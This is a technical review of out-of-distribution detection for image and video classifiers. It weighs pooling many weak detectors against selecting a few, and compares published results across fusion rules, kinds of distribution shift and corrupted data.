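The system wrongly flags 975 ID inputs in every column. In the first column, adding B nearly doubles the false alarms and catches no additional OOD inputs. In the last column, B catches every OOD input that A missed. The ID scores could be identical in all three cases, because small variations among normal images may have unrelated causes even when both detectors score one kind of OOD image as normal.

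Estimating the overlap requires stand-ins for future OOD inputs. Synthetic noise is the easiest to produce. Pasarkar and Dieng use Gaussian noise images to choose their detectors' settings, though they warn that such images may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's experiments support this warning. They searched for face rules using one OOD dataset at a time, then combined the rules with Mahalanobis and tested the combination on the other datasets. The combination usually did better than Mahalanobis alone, but not when the rules were chosen with Gaussian noise. Real images from several unrelated sources are a better choice, and counting the shared misses separately for each source shows how much the overlap varies between kinds of image.

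## Should weak detectors be kept in a large pool or dropped?

Without OOD examples, keeping a weak detector in a large pool is usually safer than dropping it. One weak detector among many does little harm, and nobody knows in advance which detector will be weak on the next distribution shift. With examples of the OOD data, searching for the best few detectors works better than pooling them all. The search has to compare whole sets, because some of the best sets contain detectors that do poorly alone. Pooling everything becomes risky when some detectors rank OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones.

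### Pooling fourteen detectors

Two studies from 2024 seem to give opposite advice. In the first, Dadalto and colleagues pooled 14 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and merged their p-values with Fisher's rule. They used no OOD data to choose or weight the detectors. The pool averaged 89.8 AUROC over eight OOD datasets. The best single detector, a cosine-similarity score called MaxCos, averaged 88.4, and the 14 detectors individually averaged 83.7.

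| OOD dataset | Pool of 14 | Best single detector | GradNorm | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 75.8 | 78.2 (RMD) | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| NINCO | 84.3 | 82.7 (MaxCos, RMD) | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Species | 88.7 | 88.2 (MaxCos) | 83.1 | 70.3 |
| SSB-Easy | 91.0 | 89.9 (MaxCos) | 76.2 | 70.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.0 | 92.2 (MaxCos) | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| Places | 93.1 | 95.8 (ReAct) | 91.1 | 60.0 |
| iNaturalist | 95.9 | 96.6 (ReAct) | 96.0 | 72.7 |
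| Textures | 96.4 | 98.4 (MaxCos) | 92.5 | 88.4 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the training data as a whole. The first three datasets are near-OOD and the other five are far-OOD.

The pool beats all its members on only four of the eight datasets, but it never trails the best member by more than 2.7 points, a gap it reaches on Places. Each of the 14 detectors trails the best by at least 7.6 points on some dataset. For example, MaxCos is 8.6 points behind RMD on SSB-Hard, and RMD is 14.5 points behind ReAct on Places. An engineer who picks one detector before seeing any OOD data risks a gap of that size.

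The result depends on the merging rule. Stouffer's rule averaged 89.6 and Tippett's 88.5, both above MaxCos. The rule that takes the largest of the 14 p-values averaged only 86.5, because one high p-value can then prevent an alarm.

The detectors rank very differently on ViT-L/16, a large transformer, than on ResNet-50. Mahalanobis, the worst detector on ResNet-50 with an average of 69.6, is the best on ViT-L/16 with 96.8. DICE, which removes the less important weights from the last layer, falls from fourth among the single detectors to last, with 76.3. The pool reaches 96.1, slightly behind Mahalanobis and ViM. Dropping Mahalanobis because of its ResNet-50 results would have removed the best detector for the transformer.

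In the Gaussian model, adding a weak detector to a large pool can lower the pool's AUROC only slightly. Suppose 13 detectors each have an AUROC of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The equal-weight sum of their scores has an AUROC of 0.912. Adding a chance-level detector that is uncorrelated with the others lowers this to 0.911, whereas adding it to only one of the 13 would lower the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.759. If the chance-level detector also has a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the pool's AUROC falls to 0.896, a larger but still modest drop.

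### Weak members in the best small sets

Dadalto and colleagues also tested every possible subset of the 14 detectors. To their surprise, removing the worst detector did not always raise the AUROC. The best set of four by average AUROC was GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos and RMD. It reached 91.4, 1.6 points above the full pool, even though GradNorm alone averages 82.6, the second-worst of the 14.

Despite its weak average, GradNorm is the third-best single detector on both Places and iNaturalist, so it is partly like the specialists discussed earlier. But this does not explain why it helps on SSB-Hard, where it scores only 63.3 alone. The best four detectors to combine there are MSP, GradNorm, ReAct and RMD, with an AUROC of 79.7. The full pool does worse on SSB-Hard than RMD alone, and marginally worse than Doctor, a score computed from all the class probabilities.

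Because this is the best of all sets of four, replacing GradNorm with any of the ten detectors outside the set would not improve it, even though nine of those ten do better than GradNorm on SSB-Hard by themselves. We can't tell whether adding GradNorm improves on the other three detectors alone, because their AUROC without it is not given.

These sets were chosen with the test labels. The figures of 91.4 and 79.7 are the best scores among the 1,001 possible sets of four detectors from 14, measured on the same images used to choose the sets. A perfect choice of four could have given these scores, but an engineer without OOD labels should expect lower ones. The best four for SSB-Easy are DICE, MaxCos, ViM and KL-Matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with typical ones. None of these four is in the best set for SSB-Hard.

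Choosing four detectors blindly is also riskier than keeping all 14. Both the average AUROC and the AUROC of the worst set improved as the sets grew.

### A chance-level member under covariate shift

Dadalto and colleagues also tested the pool on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as cartoons, graffiti, origami and other renditions. Here they judged images in windows of three rather than singly. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the scores in each window with those of 1,000 ordinary images.

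GradNorm had an AUROC of 49.7 in this test, the pool had 94.3, and the four best single detectors tied at 92.2. The test responds to both unusually high and unusually low scores, so a strong but reversed GradNorm signal should have shown up. So GradNorm's scores on these images are probably distributed much like its scores on ordinary photographs.

The pool thus performed well despite including a member at chance, but this result does not show that GradNorm contributed. Showing that would require comparing the full pool with a pool of the other 13 detectors. In the Gaussian model, adding an uncorrelated chance-level member leaves a pool of this size almost unchanged, so a pool's excellent performance is very little evidence of what each member adds.

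Tippett's merging rule did less well, reaching only 82.0 on ImageNet-R, below 12 of the 14 detectors it combined. This is possibly because a change of style raises many scores moderately, and Tippett's rule doesn't account for such agreement.

In another test, Dadalto and colleagues simulated a stream of images that became steadily more corrupted, using 19 kinds of corruption. They averaged each detector's score over a sliding window of 64 images and measured its correlation with the classifier's accuracy. The pool's correlation was 0.96, the same as for MSP and Doctor, compared with 0.91 for GradNorm and 0.81 for Mahalanobis. The pool does better than MSP on new classes, though, reaching 89.8 compared with MSP's average of 83.5.

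### Searching for a few good partners

The other 2024 study makes the opposite assumption, that the engineer has some OOD images to test on. Novello and colleagues computed 28 scores on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. They used half of the OOD images to choose a set of scores and the other half to test it. Both halves came from the same datasets, which is a large advantage over facing an unknown shift.

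With 28 scores there are 24,129 sets of two, three or four, so Novello and colleagues compared three ways to search them:

- Best pair: test all 378 pairs and keep the best.
- Sensitivity analysis: draw 1,000 random sets of up to four scores and mark those whose AUROC exceeds a chosen percentile. A logistic regression then estimates how much each score raises the chance that its set is marked.
- Beam search: start from the three best single scores, try adding every other score to each, keep the three best sets, and repeat up to a size of four.

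Each search was run with four fusion rules, which gives 12 results per benchmark, and the middle columns show their range. The last column is for a variant that used substitute OOD data to draw up the shortlists.

| Benchmark | Best single score | Chosen on real OOD images | Largest gain | Shortlisted on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.7 | 90.2–91.1 | 0.4 | 90.2–91.3 |
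| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 93.3 | 95.6–96.8 | 3.5 | 93.1–96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.4 | 80.3–82.2 | 1.8 | 80.3–82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 86.6 | 88.0–90.7 | 4.1 | 82.4–89.2 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.8 | 83.8–88.3 | 4.5 | 83.8–86.9 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 93.0 | 94.2–95.8 | 2.8 | 91.2–94.0 |

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, combining scores barely helped, and four of the 12 results were below KNN alone. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, but only with the sensitivity analysis. For every fusion rule, its set scored 2.6 to 3.1 points higher there than beam search's. This may be because beam search can only build on the strongest single scores, whereas the sensitivity analysis judges each score by how well the sets containing it perform. However, beam search did better on CIFAR-100 far-OOD.

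Some of the chosen sets included weak scores. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, one beam search selected KNN, the entropy of the class probabilities, and two scores computed after ASH. One of these two, ODIN with ASH, is the weakest of all 28 scores when used alone, with an AUROC of 58.9. The set reached 85.1 on the test images, the same as the best pair under the same fusion rule.

Novello and colleagues observed that combining more than four scores added little to the AUROC or even lowered it, so they searched only sets of up to four. For sets of more than two scores, their best copula was the one that treats the scores as independent, so modelling the dependence between scores brought no benefit.

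### Choosing on substitute data

Novello and colleagues also tried selecting sets of detectors on substitute data, for engineers who have no real OOD images. For ImageNet-200, they used images from the other 800 ImageNet classes. They shortlisted 18 pairs, 11 sets from the sensitivity analysis, and nine sets from beam search. But they used real OOD images to pick the final set from each shortlist, so the results in the last column of the table are still too favourable to the method.

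Even with that help, the substitutes worked well only for some shifts. On ImageNet-200, all 12 near-OOD results matched or beat the best single score, but seven of the 12 far-OOD results fell below it. The substitutes are photographs of other ImageNet classes, so they probably favour detector sets that are good at near-OOD detection. One result on CIFAR-100 far-OOD was 4.2 points below the best single score.

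The best single detector is a demanding baseline because finding it requires OOD labels. A set of detectors that falls one point short of it could still be better than the detector an engineer would have chosen without those labels.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

Dadalto and colleagues mainly study how to avoid a bad result when nothing is known about the shift, and a large pool does that well. Novello and colleagues instead study how high the AUROC can go when images of the expected shift are available for testing. In both studies, a well-chosen set of four detectors can beat the alternatives.

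Their statements about set size are also consistent. Adding detectors improves the average set because it makes a poor selection less likely. The best set eventually stops improving, because the best small set already contains the useful partners and further detectors mostly add noise or repeat its evidence.

The pools also differed. In the image-by-image tests on ResNet-50, none of Dadalto and colleagues' 14 detectors was below chance. The lowest was Mahalanobis on SSB-Hard, with an AUROC of 55.3. Among Novello and colleagues' 28 scores, four had AUROCs between 26 and 40 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. Pooling all 28 without selection would include these reversed scores, but none of the sets that beam search chose with the copula rule for CIFAR-10 contains them.

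Many of the 28 scores are also closely related. Sixteen are confidence scores recomputed after ReAct, ASH or SCALE, another activation-shaping method. After ASH, the Energy score and the largest logit have almost identical AUROCs on every benchmark. An equal-weight pool would count such evidence several times, whereas a search can keep only one of the related scores. A blind pool is therefore easier to defend when its members come from different families and have been tested on similar classifiers without reversing.

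### A larger hand-built ensemble

A newer design combines several detectors chosen by hand. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined five main scores, most of them after reshaping the network's features:

- the Energy score after SCALE
- ViM after VRA, which suppresses low activations and amplifies middling ones
- fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries
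- PCA, which measures how badly the main directions of variation reconstruct the features
- NME+, which measures the distance to the nearest class mean

A sixth signal checks whether the class with the nearest mean is also the class with the largest logit. It multiplies NME+'s confidence by 2 if they match and leaves it unchanged otherwise. On a ViT, the two classes matched for 90% of ImageNet images, compared with 43% to 66% of images in four OOD datasets. Used alone, this check would have an AUROC of only 0.62 on Places and 0.74 on textures. Adding this weak signal to NME+ still improved the average FPR95 slightly, from 33.50% to 32.24%.

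With BiT on ImageNet-1K, the full ensemble had an average FPR95 of 27.57%, compared with 33.19% for a version of ASH, the best of the other detectors. The lead was smaller on the ViT, 26.14% against 27.14%. On BiT, PCA alone had an AUROC of 53.1, close to chance. No experiment removed PCA from the ensemble, so its contribution is as uncertain as GradNorm's on ImageNet-R.

Rakotoarivony did test larger ensembles, adding one more score at a time on the ViT.

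| Added score | Its own AUROC | Ensemble AUROC | Ensemble FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.28 | 26.14% |
| SHE | 89.12 | 94.27 | 26.15% |
| NNGuide | 88.03 | 94.21 | 26.28% |
| GEN | 92.80 | 93.67 | 29.77% |

None of the three improved the ensemble, and GEN, the strongest by itself, harmed it by far the most. Rakotoarivony suggests that scores without new information can worsen the ensemble. The scale of the scores may matter too, because a score that varies by a large factor can dominate a product. A candidate's own AUROC was again a poor guide to its value in the set.

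The theory offered for the ensemble does not determine which scores to add. Rakotoarivony proves, under an assumption about covariances, that multiplying scores never reduces the gap between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score. But that gap depends on the scale of the scores. For example, multiplying a good score by positive random noise with a mean of 2 doubles the gap, consistent with the theorem, but lowers the AUROC because the noise scrambles the ranking. A useless score can therefore satisfy the theorem, so only the experiments can support the choice of members.

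*TriScore* (2026) offers recent evidence for small sets of detectors. It compares a new three-part detector with trios of existing detectors, fused using only ID data. A trio of GEN, KNN and MSP, combined by rank, beat the new detector on two of four classifiers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The paper concludes that much of its own gain comes from combining diverse detectors in general. But it reports the best of three fusion rules for each trio, which somewhat favors the trios because the rule is chosen after seeing the results.

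### Letting a program choose

Researchers have also tried to predict which detector will work on new data before testing any on it. *MetaOOD* (2024) trains a model on many detectors' past results across many datasets to predict how well each will do on a new dataset, then picks the detector with the highest prediction. *M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to video. It predicts the performance of nine detectors from each dataset's network features and simple statistics, such as colourfulness and the amount of motion.

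Qin and colleagues compared their choice with an average of all nine scores over 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The average did significantly worse, which they attribute to members that are weak on many datasets. Mahalanobis, for example, had an AUROC of 35.8 on one video collection and 43.0 on another when ID and OOD classes came from the same collection, but 97.1 on a third. So this pool had a member that sometimes did worse than chance, unlike Dadalto and colleagues' pool on ResNet-50. A plain average is only one way to combine detectors, so the result does not rule out a better fusion rule or a smaller set.

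The selector needs many labelled results from similar past datasets, as well as access to the new, unlabelled test inputs. Its advantage over two simpler selection methods was not statistically significant. ViM alone was the best detector on six of the 12 pairs, so much of the benefit may come from identifying when to use a different detector. Qin and colleagues plan to let the selector abstain when past data are a poor guide.

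The debate over whether to keep weak detectors began earlier in outlier detection, which looks for unusual items within one unlabelled dataset. *Less is More* (2015) argued that including inaccurate detectors worsens an ensemble, and proposed two ways to select detectors without labels. *Graph-based Selective Outlier Ensembles* (2018) gave an example in which its method picked the five best of 20 rankings.

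Selection without labels is possible because detectors reveal something about their errors by how often they agree. Suppose two detectors make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂. Their agreement rate a then satisfies

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Detectors with error rates of 10% and 20% agree on 74% of inputs, while a detector at chance agrees with any other on 50%. With three detectors, the three agreement rates determine all three error rates if most of the detectors are better than chance. *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (2016) builds on such a method, discards every detector with an estimated error of at least 50%, and weights the rest by their estimated errors.

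Dropping detectors that disagree with the rest of the pool removes reversed detectors, but it also removes chance-level detectors that might have helped in combination. The method is also hard to transfer from outlier detection to OOD detection, because outlier detection uses a dataset that already contains the outliers, while agreement on ID data alone doesn't show which detectors will catch OOD inputs. Detectors on the same network also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are.

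*LSCP* (2018) selects detectors separately for each region of the data, so it can use a detector in one region and ignore it in another. Dadalto and colleagues suggest something similar for OOD detection, weighting the detectors differently for each input. This would be most useful for specialist detectors, provided the system could recognise the inputs they suit without OOD labels.

### The cost of a larger pool

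Most post-hoc scores can share one pass through the classifier, so a pool of 14 need not take 14 times as much computation as one detector. The added computation depends on the detector. Energy needs almost none, while KNN has to search its stored features for every input. Novello and colleagues report that testing all 378 pairs of their 28 scores takes a few hours on a modern processor once the scores have been computed. They consider the extra computation a minor limitation, since combining more than four scores brings negligible improvement.

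For automatic selection on one video dataset, Qin and colleagues report about 26 minutes to compute the dataset's features, one minute to train the selector and under two seconds to choose a detector. They compare this with the roughly 80 minutes needed to train the video classifier before running the detectors directly. A system that deploys the classifier has to train it anyway, so the time saved may be much smaller.

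## Does the answer change with the kind of shift and data?

Yes, the same signal can improve a detector on one shift and worsen it on another. Signals that respond to appearance help most when OOD inputs come from a different source and ID inputs look as they did in training. They add little when only the class is new, and they cause false alarms when ID inputs become blurred or noisy. This pattern appears in both video and photographs, although few studies report results for each part of a hybrid detector separately.

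### A feature signal in video

Action-recognition networks name the action in a video clip. Many use several kinds of input, or modalities, such as colour frames, sound and optical flow (how each part of the picture moves between frames). In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a post-hoc detector for these networks from three signals.

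The multimodal signal uses a network that computes one set of logits for each modality and another from all modalities together. For each class, Doorenbos and colleagues fit a linear formula on ID clips that predicts the joint logit from the single-modality ones. On one collection of ID clips, the predicted and actual joint logits have a correlation of 0.998. For a new clip, the method converts the predicted and actual joint logits to probabilities and measures the distance between them. A large distance suggests that the modalities are combining differently than they do in ID clips.

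The feature signal resembles ViM's residual. It joins the features of all modalities into one vector and finds the directions in which training clips hardly vary, which together account for less than 0.5% of the variance. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance within those directions. The third signal is the Energy score. After rescaling the multimodal signal s and the feature signal r, the full detector ranks clips in the same order as

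log(eˢ + eʳ) + Energy.

The first term is close to the larger of s and r, so either signal can raise the alarm alone.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested every combination on Kinetics-600, a large collection of human action clips. In the near-OOD test, the network learns 129 Kinetics-600 classes and another 100 are OOD. In the far-OOD test, it learns 229 classes and the OOD clips come from HAC, a separate collection of actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better.

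| Signals used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| Feature | 71.6 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 64.8 | 46.8 |
| Multimodal and feature | 68.4 | 45.9 |
| Multimodal and Energy | 64.6 | 47.5 |
| Feature and Energy | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| All three | 64.0 | 41.6 |

Adding the feature signal to the multimodal signal lowers FPR95 by 11.2 points on far-OOD data, where the pair beats either signal alone. On near-OOD data, adding it raises FPR95 by 4.3 points. The pair still beats the feature signal there but is worse than the multimodal signal, so an engineer would do better to use the multimodal signal alone.

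A likely reason is that near-OOD clips come from the same collection as the training clips. They show similar people, places and camera work, so the features of a new action may vary in the same directions as the training features. Clips from another collection differ in many other ways, and some of those differences probably show up in directions where training clips hardly vary.

If a system received both kinds of clip, the better choice would depend on the mixture. On these figures, the pair accepts fewer OOD clips than the multimodal signal alone when more than about 28% of the OOD clips are far-OOD. This threshold is rough because the two tests use different networks and only one far-OOD dataset.

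The harm also depends on which detector the feature signal is combined with. The feature signal worsens near-OOD detection when added to the multimodal signal, but adding it to Energy leaves near-OOD FPR95 at 64.8 and lowers far-OOD FPR95 from 46.8 to 41.7.

The multimodal signal is the study's main novelty, but adding it to the other two lowers FPR95 by only 0.8 points on near-OOD and 0.1 on far-OOD. In the main experiments, the full detector's results had a standard deviation across training runs of 1.1 points on near-OOD and 2.5 on HAC, so neither gain is convincing. On near-OOD, the multimodal signal alone does almost as well as all three together.

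This may be partly because the signal overlaps with the classifier's confidence. When the predicted and actual probabilities are both concentrated almost entirely on the same class, the distance between them must be small. Both the multimodal signal and Energy can therefore miss a confident mistake.

How the detector compares the modalities also matters. An earlier training method, A2D, builds on the observation that single-modality predictions disagree more on OOD clips. Doorenbos and colleagues used that disagreement directly as a score and found it weak. Its FPR95 was 9.9 points higher than the multimodal signal's on near-OOD clips from Kinetics-600 and 16.0 points higher on far-OOD clips from another collection.

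### When sound is the weak signal

Sound is a clearer example of a weak signal that helps. Doorenbos and colleagues ran their detector with different modalities, using cooking videos from EPIC-Kitchens as ID data and Kinetics clips as far-OOD data.

| Modalities | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 86.7 | 48.5 |
| Optical flow | 93.4 | 28.9 |
| Colour frames | 97.0 | 15.4 |
| Colour frames and optical flow | 97.2 | 12.8 |
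| All three | 98.0 | 10.8 |

A detector using sound alone accepts about three times as many OOD clips as one using colour frames alone, but adding sound to the other two inputs still lowers FPR95 by 2 points. Sound comes from a different sensor, so it can differ between a kitchen and a sports hall even when the pictures look alike. Adding sound also changes the features and logits that the detector uses, so some of the gain could come from a better classifier rather than from an additional OOD score.

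The table covers only far-OOD clips, which come from another source. On near-OOD clips, where the network learns four kitchen actions and has to reject four others, the three-modality detector reached an AUROC of 65.5, while the best score based only on class probabilities reached 73.3. On far-OOD the order reversed, with 98.0 for the three-modality detector and 78.8 for the probability score. An existing hybrid detector varied even more, from 52.0 on near-OOD to 98.0 on far-OOD. Its far-OOD result therefore gave almost no indication of whether it could recognise a new action in the same kitchen.

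### Several statistics from one diffusion model

For photographs, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics that respond to different changes in appearance. Its method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. DISC adds noise to an input at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions at each level. A model trained only on ID images should clean unfamiliar ones differently.

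DISC makes this comparison in several ways:

- Mean squared error (MSE) measures differences between pixels.
- LPIPS compares the two versions in the features of another network, which makes it closer to perceived similarity.
- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure.
- Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture by recording which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it.

It also measures fine detail at several scales and the stability of the diffusion model's internal features. An isolation forest turns all these statistics into one OOD score. It repeatedly picks a statistic and a cut-off at random, and counts the cuts needed to separate an input from the ID examples. Unusual inputs need fewer cuts.

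With ImageNet as ID data, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Images counted as OOD | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM | LBP | All statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 54.4 | 62.6 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Mirrored ImageNet photographs | 50.5 | 50.6 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 61.1 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| Photographs partly covered in black | 48.2 | 68.5 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 53.0 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
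| Butterflies | 98.3 | 70.5 | 82.6 | 63.8 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 49.8 | 95.6 | 80.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.9 | 47.4 | 65.0 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Average | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes that classifiers tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

Combining the full set of statistics gives the best average, but the combination loses to the best single statistic on six of the eight datasets. It clearly beats the best single statistic only on ImageNet-O, where every statistic shown is fairly weak. On mirrored photographs, every statistic performs at chance, and so does the combination.

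MSE is almost useless on photographs partly covered in black but excellent on butterflies, while LBP shows the opposite pattern. Choosing the best statistic for every dataset would give an average of 77.5, but that requires knowing the shift in advance. The combination is never more than 15.5 points behind the best statistic, whereas each statistic used alone falls at least 34 points behind on some dataset. The combination therefore protects against a bad choice, as Dadalto and colleagues' large pool did, but it loses more performance on individual shifts than their pool did.

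The isolation forest probably contributes to that drop in performance. If black patches change mainly the texture statistic, most of the forest's random cuts fall on statistics that look normal. A rule more sensitive to a single extreme value might do better on such images, but it would also be more sensitive to extreme values that arise by chance.

### Keeping the signals separate

Weak signals can also help identify the kind of shift, which a single fused score usually hides. A blurred image and an image from a new class may receive the same score, although a system might sharpen the first and reject the second. Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that, unless a score determines the input completely, different distributions can produce exactly the same scores, in which case no threshold can separate them.

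A small network was trained on labelled examples to identify which OOD dataset an image came from. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its accuracy was between 32% and 53% when it used the score of just one of ten existing detectors. With all ten scores, its accuracy rose to 71%, about the same as with the DISC statistics. On ImageNet, it reached only 34% with all ten scores, compared with 62% with DISC.

Removing any one group of DISC statistics lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The smallest loss could easily be due to chance, but no removal raised accuracy. For this task, a statistic that separates ID from OOD poorly can still be useful if it separates one kind of OOD image from another. But the training examples have to cover the kinds of shift the system will encounter. When Jaziri and colleagues grouped the images without labels, ImageNet accuracy fell to 48%.

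### What early and late layers respond to

Each unit in an early layer of a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of pixels, so it responds to local patterns such as edges and textures. Blur weakens edges and noise creates false ones, so both change these early features directly. Later layers combine information from larger areas. Training favors features in these layers that differ between classes and stay similar within a class, so they depend more on what the object is.

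Early layers are not necessarily the best place to detect OOD images that are blurred or noisy. A corruption can change ID and OOD images alike, and a layer remains useful only if the two groups still differ there. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* by applying the same 15 corruptions to both groups and counting corrupted images of known classes as ID.

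Noise generally harmed OOD detection more in late layers, while blur and brightness changes harmed it more in early ones. Blur may remove the fine detail that early layers use but leave the overall shape intact. Noise may disturb the final features more because its effects build up from layer to layer. Both explanations are conjecture. The pattern also has exceptions. In one comparison under Gaussian noise, the last block of layers alone did better than all layers combined.

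Since the corruption is unknown in advance, Lee and colleagues average the scores of several layers. Their detector, DART, processes a stream of images in batches. In each layer it keeps two reference points, one for ID images and one for OOD images. If an image's features lie at distances D_ID and D_OOD from these points, its OOD score is

D_ID / (D_ID + D_OOD).

DART uses MSP to divide the first batch into two groups, then updates the ID and OOD reference points as more images arrive. An image three units from the ID point and one unit from the OOD point scores 0.75.

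In distinguishing corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs from corrupted textures, the average over layers had a higher mean AUROC than any single layer. It also varied less across the 15 corruptions, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points compared with 25.8 for the best single layer. The main benefit is that no one has to guess which layer will still work under a new corruption.

In DART's main tests, half of every batch consists of OOD images, which gives it an advantage that most post-hoc detectors lack. In a separate test, its AUROC fell from 96.5 to 70.3 when the OOD share dropped from one half to one tenth. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the reference points more slowly restored AUROC to 96.2, but a deployed system may not have balanced batches to start with.

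### Fusing layers with fixed weights

Fusing layers does not always help under corruption. Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one using only penultimate-layer features and the other a weighted sum over several layers. They set the weights using artificial OOD data, made by slightly altering images to mislead the classifier. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

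| OOD dataset | Clean, one layer | Clean, several layers | Corrupted, one layer | Corrupted, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 75.6 | 88.8 | 61.6 | 79.3 |
| Places365 scenes | 59.3 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 48.5 |
| LSUN scenes | 80.0 | 97.3 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| iSUN scenes | 78.5 | 96.6 | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| Textures | 56.5 | 88.0 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The extra layers improve detection on all five datasets when the images are clean, sometimes by more than 30 points. On corrupted images, they still help with house numbers and textures but make detection worse on all three scene datasets. Testing only on clean images would not reveal this. The weights suited the clean images, but the most heavily weighted layers may have become unreliable after corruption.

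Corruption can even reverse a detector's ranking. On a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 80.6 on clean images and 26.3 on corrupted ones, so a corrupted photograph of a known class usually scored as more unusual than a corrupted OOD photograph. Energy's AUROC fell only from 85.5 to 76.2. In the Gaussian model, an equal-weight sum of these two scores, if uncorrelated, would have an AUROC of 91 on clean images and only 52 on corrupted ones. GradNorm's AUROC rose with corruption, from 57.3 to 77.4.

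### When corrupted images should pass

Jaziri and colleagues count ImageNet-C as OOD, and Dadalto and colleagues did the same with ImageNet-R, but Lee and colleagues count corrupted ImageNet photographs as ID. An engineer has to decide whether to count images like these as OOD or ID before adding an appearance signal.

Invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a base score rises by one standard deviation for every OOD image and ignores blur. A second, uncorrelated score rises by 1.5 standard deviations whenever an image is blurred or comes from an unfamiliar source, but ignores the class. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on sharp ID images, the Gaussian model gives these shares of flagged images:

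| Image | Base score alone | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, sharp | 5% | 5% |
| Known class, blurred | 5% | 28% |
| New class, familiar appearance | 26% | 17% |
| New class, unfamiliar appearance | 26% | 55% |

With the appearance score added, the detector catches twice as many far-OOD images but fewer near-OOD images. It also flags more than a quarter of the blurred images that should pass.

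If the threshold were raised until only 5% of blurred ID images triggered an alarm, the sum would catch just 17% of sharp far-OOD images, fewer than the base score alone. If the same blur also raised the OOD images' appearance scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the sum would again catch 55% of them. Lee and colleagues study this situation, in which fog or poor light affects everything the camera records.

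Even an adaptive detector such as DART can fail when the ID and OOD images are not equally corrupted. With ImageNet as the ID data and plant and animal photographs as the OOD data, DART had an AUROC of 90.4% when both were corrupted at the highest severity. When the OOD images were instead corrupted at the lowest severity, its AUROC fell to 0.29%. DART still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it treated the heavily corrupted ID images as OOD.

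Lee and colleagues also calculate FPR95 separately for each batch, so the threshold adapts to that batch's corrupted ID images. A system with a threshold fixed on clean images could raise many more false alarms than these figures suggest.

### Single pixels in road scenes

A self-driving car needs to know which part of a picture is unfamiliar, so its detector has to score every pixel. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, combined Energy with a feature score called NECO. NECO measures how much of a pixel's feature vector lies along the main directions of the ID features. If μ is the average ID feature vector and P projects onto those directions, the ratio for a pixel with features h is

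‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖.

A low ratio suggests that the pixel is OOD. Zhang, Huang and Cao standardise both scores on ID images, then weight NECO by 0.6 and Energy by 0.4.

On a small set of road scenes with 19 known classes, NECO had an AUROC of 82.8, Energy 81.7 and their sum 85.4. Neither detector is weak, so the result provides little evidence about chance-level detectors, but it does show that combining two similar scores can improve on both. Under the Gaussian model, the sum would reach about 90 if the scores were uncorrelated, and a correlation of about 0.54 would explain the lower result. The two scores probably use much of the same evidence or make many of their mistakes on the same pixels.

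The sum also beat an ensemble of several networks, which scored 81.2, while using only one network. The ensemble's scores were high along the borders between objects, where a pixel's class is often uncertain even in familiar scenes. The sum's scores were more continuous across the unfamiliar objects.

However, if the car has to catch 98% of OOD pixels, the ensemble raises fewer false alarms. Zhang, Huang and Cao suggest that Energy gives unusually high scores to some difficult ID pixels. For a safety system, the false-alarm rate at such a high detection rate may matter more than the AUROC.

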